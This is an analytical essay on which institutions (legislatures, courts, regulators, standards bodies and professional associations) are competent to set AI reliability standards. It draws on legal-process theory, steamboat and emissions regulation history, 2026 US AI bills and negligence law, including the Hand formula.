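# Which Institutions Are Competent to Set Technical Standards for AI Reliability

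## What an AI reliability standard decides, and how institutions are compared

An AI reliability standard sets how often an AI system may be wrong and how to check. Lawmakers have begun to require reliability without specifying how much. Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, makers of high-risk systems will have to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act gives no figure for either. Some institution has to set the figure and the test for meeting it, and the candidates are legislatures, courts, regulatory agencies, standards bodies and professional associations. Lawyers and economists have argued since the 1930s about how to choose among such institutions.

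Reliability means how consistently an AI system does its intended job under stated conditions and at a stated error rate. Software that reads typed forms correctly 999 times in 1,000 may do much worse on handwriting, so a buyer who knows only the first figure can't judge how well it will read handwritten forms.

A technical standard is a document that specifies a measure, test method, threshold or process in enough detail for someone to check compliance. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, give the USB-C connector and procedures for testing safety as examples. They exclude the many published lists of AI principles, because a list that names "robustness" as an aim gives a developer little idea how to build anything.

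A verification requirement specifies the evidence a developer must produce to show that a system is reliable enough. For example, if a standard sets a threshold of no more than one error in 1,000, the verification requirement might be that the developer prove it on 3,000 cases the buyer picks at random. Without such a requirement, the threshold is hard to enforce.

### Four choices inside one number

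Whoever writes a reliability standard makes four choices, knowingly or not: what counts as an error, how much error is acceptable, which test cases represent real use, and what evidence is enough. In an invented example, a welfare agency wants to buy an AI system that reads benefit claims and flags those that look fraudulent. The agency receives a million claims a year, of which 20,000, or 2 per cent, are fraudulent.

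The system can err by flagging an honest claim or by passing a fraudulent one. If a vendor combines the two into a single accuracy figure, software that flagged nobody could be advertised as 98 per cent accurate, because it would be wrong on only 20,000 claims in a million. If a flag on an honest claim only sends the file to an investigator, who clears it within a week, the agency's managers may well think the system made no error. A claimant who missed the rent that week will disagree, and no statistical method settles the matter. Suppose the agency sides with the claimant and counts every flag on an honest claim as an error.

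The next decision is how many wrongful flags to allow. With 980,000 honest claims a year, a limit of one wrongful flag per 1,000 honest claims would allow 980 wrongly flagged people a year, and a limit of one per 100,000 would allow about ten. A screening system of this sort normally has an adjustable cut-off, and moving it to spare honest claimants also lets more fraud through. Engineers can tell the agency roughly how much fraud each limit would let through, but they cannot work out how many missed frauds are worth accepting to spare one honest person.

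Now the agency asks for proof. It collects *n* claims that it knows to be honest and runs the system on them, and the system flags none. Let *p* be the true rate at which the system flags honest claims. The chance that it handles any one test claim correctly is 1 − *p*, and if the cases are independent the chance that it handles all of them correctly is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a bad system that chance is tiny, so a clean run is good evidence against large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would have given a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value left standing solves

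(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. To show fewer than 1 error in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 error-free cases (2,995 without the approximation). To show fewer than 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. Somebody also has to establish the truth about every test claim. At an hour a file, 3,000 claims would take one investigator under two years, and 300,000 would take about 170 years.

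The 95 per cent is the share of systems exactly at the limit that the test would fail, not the probability that a given system meets the limit. About one in twenty such systems would pass. The test also fails many good products. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the agency's limit, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only about 22 per cent of the time. An agency in a hurry could ask for 80 per cent confidence, which takes about 1,600 cases without an error, and a cautious one could ask for 99 per cent, which takes about 4,600. Raising the confidence level increases the vendor's risk that a good product fails and reduces the claimant's risk of facing a bad product that passed.

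All of this holds only if the test claims are independent draws from the same population of claims the system will handle in use, a condition the formula does not show. Three thousand claims from 300 households, each filing ten near-identical monthly forms, provide little more information than 300 independent claims. Last year's claims may also not resemble next year's, particularly once fraudsters learn what the system checks for.

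Small groups are the biggest problem. Suppose seasonal workers, who have irregular incomes, file 1 per cent of honest claims. A random sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them, and even if none of the 30 is wrongly flagged, the test cannot rule out an error rate of about 9.5 per cent for the group. A system that wrongly flagged 9.5 per cent of seasonal workers, and nobody else, would actually meet the agency's standard, since its overall rate would be 0.95 per 1,000.

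If the agency also wants to bound the rate of missed fraud at 1 in 1,000, it needs 3,000 known frauds. If 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, its investigators would have to check about 150,000 randomly chosen claims to find that many.

Deciding what counts as an error and how much error to tolerate requires value judgments. Technical advice can help, for instance by identifying error rates that no system can reach, but it does not settle these questions. Choosing test cases is mostly technical work that requires knowledge of sampling and of how claims arrive. But whether to test seasonal workers separately is a question of fairness, and a statistician who leaves them in the general pool has answered it. Deciding how much evidence is enough also involves both kinds of choice, because the formula is mathematical but the confidence level depends on a decision about who should carry the risk.

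This mixture of technical and political questions makes it hard to decide which institution should set the standard. If people who understand sampling write all of it, they will settle several political questions, perhaps without noticing. If elected politicians write it, they may set a threshold of 1 in 100,000 without realizing that it requires 300,000 test cases.

### Five institutions and what makes their rules binding

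The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) defines the three public institutions in an article on AI regulation. Legislatures consist of elected officials who enact general laws and set up regulatory structures. Regulatory agencies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, are bodies of specialists that legislatures create and empower to oversee one industry or problem. Courts decide particular disputes and enforce legal standards, and they usually have some authority over agencies.

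The other two are partly or wholly outside government. A standards body is a private or semi-public organisation that writes technical standards by consensus of its members. Those that come up repeatedly in AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the engineers' institute IEEE and Europe's CEN-CENELEC. A professional association is a body of practitioners, such as doctors, accountants or lawyers, that sets rules of practice for its members.

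| Institution | Instrument | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Statute | The constitution, which gives statutes force over everyone in the territory |
| Court | Judgment | The court's power over the parties; in common-law countries, also precedent, which later courts follow |
| Regulatory agency | Regulation | A statute that delegates the power to make it |
| Standards body | Consensus standard | Nothing by itself; it binds once a contract, a purchaser or a law demands it |
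| Professional association | Professional rule | The power to discipline or expel members, often with a state licence behind it |

In the welfare example, a legislature might forbid the agency from stopping anyone's payment based on a flag alone. A judge might award damages to a wrongly flagged claimant and hold that a careful agency would have tested the system first. A regulator might set the limit at 1 in 1,000, while a standards body would more naturally write the sampling procedure. An auditors' association could forbid its members from certifying a system they had not tested on fresh claims.

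Unlike the other kinds of standard, a consensus standard is adopted voluntarily. Mueller and Yoo explain that market forces drive adoption. A single firm can sometimes create a standard alone when everybody adopts its product, as Nvidia did for a time with its CUDA software for AI chips. Law can give a private standard some legal force, as with the EU's harmonised standards, which support particular EU laws.

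### Comparing real institutions with each other

The idea that different decisions belong to different institutions has a long history in American law schools. *The Making of The Legal Process* (Eskridge and Frickey, 1994) credits Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, with the concept of institutional competence. Frankfurter held that each organ of government has its own special competence, so good government depends on working out which institution should decide what and how institutions can cooperate, as well as on finding the best policy. His student Henry Hart, with Albert Sacks, built a Harvard course on the idea. Their teaching materials, *The Legal Process*, circulated in a "tentative edition" from 1958 and were not published as a book until 1994.

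An early version of the course, which Hart prepared with two colleagues in 1941, began by asking how far a railway is liable for damage to goods that it stores after the journey. Students traced the answer through private practice, an 1854 Massachusetts judgment and the case law after it, then legislation, then administrative regulation. Walter Gellhorn, one of the two colleagues, concluded that courts are poorly equipped to learn the social and economic facts behind a policy, whereas legislatures can hold investigations, appoint commissions and delegate to agencies.

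Hart later added a sharper criticism, that the 1854 judge had asked what would make a good rule when he should have reasoned from established principle. A judge who picked 1 in 1,000 because it seemed about right would be open to the same criticism.

Kennedy (2022), a critic of the course, gives the clearest account of its underlying theory in *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought*, a paper he wrote as a law student in 1970. The paper reconstructs the theory as a division between two kinds of work. "Elaboration" applies accepted rules to particular people and past events. The parties expect a correct answer, and the task suits a court, a small body of experts who give written reasons. "Free adaptation" changes the rules. It concerns groups and the future, has no single correct answer, and suits a large assembly whose members know how to compromise. Under this theory, institutions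 should keep to the tasks that, in Hart and Sacks's phrase, "they are good for."

Deciding whether a system wrongly flagged Mrs Jones, under a definition everyone accepts, is elaboration, while deciding how many such errors the country will tolerate is free adaptation. Hart and Sacks also recognised a third function, developing facts and technical knowledge, but treated it as subsidiary to the other two. That ranking fits AI reliability poorly, because finding out how often a system fails may be most of the work.

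Kennedy's own objection is more fundamental, as he argues that the legal materials a judge must elaborate contradict one another. In high-stakes cases, the judge therefore chooses between them on moral or political grounds, however sincerely he tries not to. The word "appropriate" in a statute on accuracy invites such a choice, because a judge looking for its purpose will find that legislators wanted both safe systems and cheap ones.

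Lon Fuller made the best-known argument about the limits of courts in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He held that the defining feature of adjudication is that people take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who must decide on that basis. A task is therefore unsuitable for courts if this kind of participation would lose its meaning. He had in mind problems he called polycentric, or "many centered", in which every part of the answer affects every other part.

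His main example is a court that sets all prices. A rise in the price of aluminium changes the demand for many kinds of steel, plastic and wood, and each of those changes has further effects. A rise of four cents would have different effects from a rise of three and would affect different parties, so nobody could say in advance who ought to be in the courtroom. He compares this to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand redistributes tension across the whole web and a pull twice as hard produces a new pattern, especially if a strand snaps.

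Reliability thresholds work much like this. Suppose a wrongly flagged claimant sues and the judge orders the agency to raise its cut-off. More fraud gets through, investigators' caseloads change, money moves between budgets, and other claimants' waits for payment get longer or shorter. None of these other people is a party to the case. Fuller saw the same problem in a case about a level crossing. A court might hold a railway negligent for failing to build an underpass at one crossing, even though building underpasses along the entire line would kill more people, for example through blasting accidents, than it saved.

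Fuller wrote that almost all disputes have some polycentric element, and that courts should avoid only those in which it is too large for adjudication. Judges who treat precedents flexibly can handle more polycentric disputes, since they can adjust the doctrine as new consequences appear. He thought only managerial direction and contract were suited to problems beyond that limit.

A Harvard teaching essay, *The Legal Process School*, records two replies to Fuller. The first is that he derived his limits on adjudication from an idea of its purpose and had no data showing that courts did work beyond those limits badly. The second came from Abram Chayes, another Harvard professor, who pointed out in the 1970s that American judges were already supervising the reform of schools and prisons, and urged lawyers to accept "disorderly, pragmatic institutional overlap."

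The other reply, which applies to the whole tradition, is that giving a decision to the right institution does not tell that institution which decision is right. The essay's example is racial segregation, which the Hart and Sacks materials did not address even though they appeared four years after the Supreme Court's school desegregation ruling. Similarly, the best body to set a reliability standard must still choose an acceptable error rate, and it can follow every procedure correctly and choose a bad one.

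In a 1969 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), the economist Harold Demsetz criticized colleagues who called an existing arrangement inefficient because it fell short of an ideal. In the approach he preferred, "the relevant choice is between alternative real institutional arrangements." An ideal can still serve as a yardstick if the analyst measures every practical option against it.

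Demsetz named three fallacies of what he called the nirvana approach, and all three can arise in AI policy. People commit the fallacy of the greener grass when they observe that courts are slow and conclude that an agency would be better, without examining any agency. They commit the free-lunch fallacy when they demand 300,000 test cases as if nobody had to pay for them. A rule that relies on vendors to test their own products with complete detachment would be an example of the fallacy that people could be different. Even Demsetz found it hard to compare institutions properly. Cole (2013) notes the irony that, two years before the essay that named these fallacies, he had analysed a single institution while purporting to compare several.

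Mueller and Yoo apply Demsetz's argument to AI governance. Their ideal regulator would be democratically accountable, expert, quick, specific and cheap to run, and they point out that these qualities conflict, since accountability takes time and detailed rules go out of date soonest. They therefore ask which real arrangement comes closest to the ideal. But they mostly compare private standards with government regulation and largely leave out courts and professional associations, so their comparison does not establish which of the five candidate institutions is best.

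The legal scholar Neil Komesar argued in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that lawyers and economists concentrate on choosing social goals and neglect an equally important decision, which is whether the market, the political process or the courts should pursue them. *Understanding Global Governance* (Komesar, Maduro and colleagues, 2014) calls the usual mistake "single institutionalism", in which an analyst lists the present decision-maker's faults and then assumes that another would do better. Fuller gives good reasons to think that courts handle interlocking problems badly, but his argument is incomplete without an account of how badly agencies and legislatures handle them. Komesar suspects that large numbers and complexity impair every institution, so a problem that defeats the courts may well defeat the others too.

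Komesar also suggests predicting how each institution will fail by looking at who takes part. Taking part requires time and money, so people do it only when they have enough at stake. A firm that sells fraud-detection software has good reason to send an engineer to two years of meetings on how to measure wrongful flags. A claimant who might one day be flagged has almost none, though claimants as a group may have far more to lose than the firm. The same imbalance appears in legislative lobbying and, in another form, in court, where an individual will rarely sue over a week's delay in payment. It is therefore useful to compare how unequal participation becomes in each institution.

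The last of the classic texts, *Interpretation and Institutions* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2003), imagines an old statute that bans any colour additive that "causes cancer". Decades later, chemists can detect carcinogens at such low levels that the ban covers many additives, including some about as dangerous as eating two peanuts containing the permitted trace of a natural toxin. The paper argues that grand theories of democracy or interpretation cannot settle whether a court should apply the statute's words or its purpose, and that scholars need to look at the capacities of the institutions involved and the consequences of each approach. In the terms used earlier, the legislature had fixed the acceptable amount of error at zero and left the evidence open, so the meaning of the standard changed without a vote when the evidence improved.

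Judge Richard Posner, in his *Reply*, called the first half of this thesis "correct but obvious" and denied that earlier scholars had neglected the point. He also complained that Sunstein and Vermeule had offered no feasible way of studying the question better. They answered in *Interpretive Theory in Its Infancy* that his disagreements were minor and that they had at least tried to identify the empirical questions. Posner's complaint about method is the one that matters here. Everyone in this tradition agrees that real institutions should be compared, but most comparisons have been theoretical. Evidence of how legislatures, courts or standards bodies behaved when they had to set a technical requirement is worth more than another account of what each is suited to do.

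### Where the positions part

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) applied the question of institutional competence to AI. Later writers on the subject disagree mainly about knowledge, speed, influence and timing.

The dispute over knowledge is about who has the relevant expertise. Engineers at AI companies know their systems best, but a benefits caseworker may know more about what an unusual claim looks like. An institution that can question only one of them will write a poor test. An outside institution's competence therefore depends heavily on whether it can obtain this knowledge by subpoena, by hiring or by inviting people to a committee, or has to take the company's word.

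Speed matters because rules tend to fall behind the technology they govern, which lawyers call the pacing problem. A private committee can in principle revise a document faster than a parliament can amend a statute. But a reliability standard may not need constant revision, because even if a test method becomes outdated quickly, the judgment that 980 wrongful flags a year are too many could last for decades.

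Influence covers both Komesar's question of who takes part and the danger of capture, in which a rule-maker comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. Defenders of public bodies point to elections and judicial review as safeguards. Their opponents answer that companies also lobby legislatures and hire away regulators, so an argument from capture has to show that one institution is more prone to it than another.

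Some people want proof before a system is used, while others would rely on judgment after harm occurs. To meet the strictest threshold above, the agency would need to assemble 300,000 verified honest claims before switching the system on, according to the rule of three. If it switched the system on immediately, it would receive 980,000 honest claims in the first year, more than three times as many, and wrongful flags would affect real claimants.

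## The case for legislatures

How many honest claimants a welfare agency may wrongly flag is a value judgment, and supporters of legislatures argue that people whom voters can remove should make it. If a committee of engineers accepts one wrongful flag per 1,000 honest claims, the 980 people wrongly flagged each year can fairly ask who agreed to that on their behalf. They would know whom to blame if parliament had accepted that rate, and they could campaign to change it.

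Legislatures also have two powers that other institutions mostly get from them. They control public money, so a legislature that demands a limit of 1 in 100,000 can also pay for the 170 years of investigators' time that proving compliance would take. And a statute binds every firm in the country on the same day, including firms that never joined a standards committee and have never faced a lawsuit.

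This argument is about authority, and a legislature with full authority could still write a bad test. The US Congress has written technical requirements into law often enough to show how that happens.

### Steamboat boilers, 1838 and 1852

Boilers on early American steamboats often exploded, and the states were the first to try to prevent these explosions. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states followed over the next decade. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that each law covered only travel within its own state, which made the laws almost useless for boats that crossed state lines.

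*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how the government paid for research when Congress did not know why steamboat boilers exploded. After an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed some 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the House told the Treasury Secretary to investigate, and he funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Between 1831 and 1836 the institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry. Among other things, they disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded.

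Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The act required an inspection every six months but gave inspectors no criteria for passing or failing a boiler. Owners paid the inspector $5 a visit, his only income from the job, and many inspections were cursory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector learned almost nothing from looking at a boiler without testing it under pressure. The act also made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

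The 1852 act added specific requirements that the earlier one lacked. It capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and pumping it to one and a half times its working pressure. Congress also required safety valves, one of them in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it, and iron plate stamped by quality. The government now paid the inspectors, who could license engineers and order repairs.

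Langlois and colleagues used shipping directories to correct the accident record for the western rivers, then divided it by the estimated miles that passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly rates over three periods gives the following.

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, before any federal law took hold | 34 | 286 |
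| 1839–1852, under the 1838 act | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860, under the 1852 act | 2 | 28 |

Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s. After allowing for that trend, Langlois and colleagues found no effect from the weak 1838 act and a large one from the 1852 act. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the two acts equally, because the death rate fell by 69 per cent after each. Explosions per mile in 1853 were 77 per cent below the level that the earlier trend predicted. By 1860 the gap had shrunk to 42 per cent, because the predicted rate was still falling. On these figures, the 1852 act brought forward by some years an improvement that would partly have come anyway.

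A new pump may also explain some of the sudden drop. It spread just before 1852 and kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat sat at the dock. Langlois and colleagues were disputing the historian John Burke's 1966 account of an unregulated industry that failed until Congress stepped in. They suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its rules did, but their regressions don't test this because they include no measure of research.

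The delay is harder to defend. Sixteen years passed between the end of the Franklin Institute's experiments and a law that included a real test. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law student's history of the two acts, lists as reasons opposition from owners, disagreement over causes and doubts about whether Congress had the constitutional power to act.

Disasters moved Congress more than statistics did. In the 1840s, exploding boilers killed people on western steamboats at a rate of about 40 to 140 per billion miles travelled. American cars killed about 105 people per billion vehicle-miles in the mid-1940s. People may reasonably mind deaths from a boiler that somebody else neglected more than an equal number of road deaths, though an expert might conclude that the public overreacted to steamboats. A legislature, unlike an engineering committee, is entitled to act on that preference.

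### A limit nobody knew how to meet

The Clean Air Act of 1970 went further by requiring emission cuts that no engineer could yet achieve. New cars had to emit 90 per cent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than 1970 models by the 1975 model year, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade association for makers of emission controls, says Congress based these targets on the reductions it thought healthy air would require. *Milestones*, a timeline from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the limits in grams per mile as 0.41 for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

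Carmakers predicted that the Clean Air Act would be ruinous. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a collection of such forecasts, quotes Lee Iacocca of Ford calling the bill "a threat to the entire American economy".

The deadlines slipped repeatedly. EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, at first refused the companies an extra year, and a federal appeals court sent the decision back to him. In April 1973 he granted the year but imposed interim limits, which Time magazine called a compromise. That June his acting successor wrote to two senators that the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon limits were technologically feasible, according to a speech by Senator Edmund Muskie in the Congressional Record. Congress allowed another year in 1974. In 1975, with fuel prices high and the economy in recession, EPA allowed one more, and in 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable.

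New cars had to meet the hydrocarbon limit from 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981, six years late, though some models received waivers. Congress relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram from 1981, and the original limit of 0.4 gram took effect only with 1994 models. The companies were right that they could not meet the original deadline, but the shutdown they predicted did not happen. Most 1975 cars already had catalytic converters, which American carmakers had little reason to fit before the law.

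The 1970 Clean Air Act wrote its target for cutting car emissions into the statute, so Congress had to vote in public whenever it wanted to weaken it. An agency could have let its own target lapse more quietly. The target also worked because emissions have a fixed unit, grams per mile, and EPA could write a driving test to measure them. An order to cut an AI system's errors by 90 per cent would mean little until someone had defined what counts as an error and chosen the cases to test.

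### Numbers that go out of date

A limit in a statute can stay in force after the science behind it has changed. In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause to the food law. The clause bars any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, at any dose. At the time, chemists could detect many substances only at parts per million. As their instruments improved, they found carcinogens in more and more products, at ever smaller doses.

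The agencies tried to make exceptions for trivial risks, and the courts stopped them. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not approve a dye with an estimated cancer risk of one in 19 billion, because Congress had allowed no exceptions in a matching clause for colourings. Another court applied the same reasoning to pesticide residues in 1992. In 1996 Congress took pesticides out of the clause and gave them a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The zero rule still applies to other additives. Under that rule, the FDA withdrew approval of the food dye Red No. 3 in January 2025, while stating that the dye causes tumours in male rats through a process that doesn't occur in humans.

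Congress had the right to set the limit at zero, but it was wrong to give nobody the power to adjust the rule when measurement improved, and then to take 38 years to adjust part of it.

Nobody can yet measure how dangerous an AI model is, so some legislators have used the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which developers can count, as a proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and gives its developer extra duties to test the model and report incidents. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

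Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several benchmarks. By outside estimates, DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train the underlying model, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Critics took this as proof that the number of training operations no longer indicates what a model can do.

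Defenders reply that the threshold only determines which developers regulators examine. A developer knows how much computing power it will use before training begins, a regulator can check that figure against the company's chips, and small firms fall well below the threshold. Large developers can also copy an efficient method and apply it with more computing power, so the biggest training runs should still produce most of the strongest models. This reply works for the EU, where the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold and can change the threshold itself. It works less well for a statute that lets officials move the threshold in only one direction, as the main bill in Congress does.

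### Drafting for AI in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required outside audits twice a year for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have barred states for three years from passing laws about how developers build models. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Congress had already failed twice to override state AI laws, once when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze from a budget bill.

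The sponsors returned on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill based on the draft. It requires one audit a year instead of two and replaces the general freeze with a bar on new state rules about catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the Illinois bill pioneered the audit requirement. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires less than any of the federal drafts. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents.

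The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets specific numerical thresholds and penalties. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an official in the Commerce Department may raise that figure but not lower it. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies that break the reporting and audit rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, and those that defy an emergency order restricting a model up to $10 million.

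The bill defines an acceptable level of protection as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it does not say what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. Private verifiers would propose the benchmarks and methods for judging this when they apply for a licence, and the Commerce official would approve them. The drafters specified precisely which companies to cover but left others to decide how much risk the public must bear, although that decision is the main reason to involve a legislature. The omission is understandable, since nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to put a figure in a statute, but the drafters could still have said whether a one-in-a-thousand chance per year is too high.

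Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would delegate more openly. Her six-point framework of 7 October has no legislative text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the standards, and government and outside testers would check models continuously. An aide said the penalties would "come out during discussions". Anthropic, the AI developer, wrote its own draft, which would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent disaster that would kill or badly hurt over 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the company agreed to reconsider those thresholds after safety advocates attacked them.

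Congress has enacted none of these. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and on 29 September company leaders signed a voluntary accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won both chambers in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear on 1 December what sort of AI law the new majority would write. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. For now, the frontier safety statutes in force in the United States are state laws, as the steamboat laws were before 1838. However, a state with AI companies inside its borders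 has more leverage than Alabama had over boats passing through.

Canada's government tried leaving the technical content out of its AI bill. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, would have regulated "high-impact" systems. It left the definition of high impact, and most of what the systems' makers had to do, to regulations that the government expected to spend about two years writing after the act passed. Critics objected that members of Parliament could not judge a law whose substance did not exist yet. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle in April 2023 and sent it to committee, though members had no list of systems for which to debate an acceptable rate of error. In late 2023 the minister responsible offered amendments that listed types of high-impact system, such as software for hiring. The committee was still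 working through the bill in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament and every unfinished government bill lapsed. The House never held a final vote on it.

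## The case for courts

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its website chatbot accurate. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow that, and it refused him the money. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812. It needed no AI statute to do this, and Canada's AI bill was still in committee at the time. The tribunal did not say how accurate a chatbot has to be.

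Cuéllar (2019), then a justice of California's Supreme Court, makes the general argument for courts in *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that society already regulates AI through the common law, the rules on contracts, property and injuries that judges develop by deciding cases. These rules apply to a new product from the day somebody sells it, and he calls them "a kind of first-draft regulatory framework". Ramakrishnan similarly argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that, while regulation set in advance stays weak, tort law, which makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause, will largely govern how companies develop the most advanced models.

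Courts have some advantages over standards committees. A committee writing a test has to imagine how software will fail, whereas the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* had the chatbot's words and the airline's policy in front of it. A judge cannot put off a case until experts agree on a measure, and later judges can narrow or overrule a ruling that works badly.

American courts can also make companies hand over internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco companies in the 1990s brought out tens of millions of pages when the FDA had no power over cigarettes. If software wrongly flagged a benefit claimant, the claimant's lawyer could ask for the vendor's test results, including any undisclosed tests on seasonal workers.

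But courts do not always use this power. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consult a risk score at sentencing, although neither the judge nor the defendant could see how the software calculated it. The court asked only for a written warning with such scores. Cuéllar doubts that this was enough. He argues that judges cannot assess whether somebody took reasonable care unless they can find out how the decision was made, so AI systems must give reasons that lawyers and informed laypeople can discuss.

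### From "reasonable care" to an error rate

Most claims of this kind rest on negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. The word "reasonable" is as vague as "appropriate", the word the EU's AI Act uses for the accuracy it requires, and courts have had to find ways to make it definite.

Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, offered the best-known method in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, as he had been for 21 hours. Hand asked whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of taking precautions (*B*). An owner is careless if

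*B* < *P* × *L*.

The hypothetical welfare agency shows how this produces a technical standard. Its software wrongly flags 1 honest claim in 1,000, or 980 a year. Suppose each wrongful flag costs the claimant an average of $600 in late fees and lost deposits. The vendor could have added one or two manual checks before a flag took effect.

| Precaution | Cost per year | Wrongful flags left | Harm prevented per year |
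|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker checks every flag | $300,000 | 196 | 784 × $600 = $470,400 |
| A second caseworker checks again | $250,000 more | 98 | 98 × $600 = $58,800 |

Leaving out the first check was careless because it would have prevented more harm than it cost, but leaving out the second was not. The court has in effect set a limit of 196 wrongful flags in 980,000 honest claims, or 1 in 5,000, even if the figure never appears in its judgment.

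The result depends heavily on what a wrongful flag costs. At $300 each, the first check would prevent only $235,200 of harm and the vendor would win, as it would at any figure below about $383. Hand's formula therefore still requires a value judgment, because a jury has to set *L* by deciding what a missed rent payment is worth. Hand himself put no numbers into the formula, and judges usually tell American juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done.

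The other figures come from expert witnesses. One side's statistician estimates how many wrongful flags the extra check would have caught, the other side's disputes the estimate, and the jury chooses between them. The vendor will probably also argue that it followed an industry standard. In an ordinary negligence case, following or breaching such a standard is evidence of whether the vendor took reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. Courts disagree about how much weight an organisation's own rules deserve. Cuéllar cites a 2010 Connecticut ruling that let a hospital's procedures, explained by an expert, establish the standard of care, and a 2010 Kentucky ruling that found a hospital's training manual insufficient.

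### Tugs without radios

Fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, Hand decided the leading case on industry custom. In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tugs on the same coast had taken shelter after their captains received a radio weather report. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their captains' private sets, which did not work.

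In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held two tugs at fault for lacking working radios, even though tug companies did not generally supply them. A suitable set cost little, and the government broadcast forecasts twice a day. Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually whatever people in the trade do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged", and courts must in the end decide what is required. Defenders of courts see this as a judge's great advantage over a committee of tug owners, which might never have required radios.

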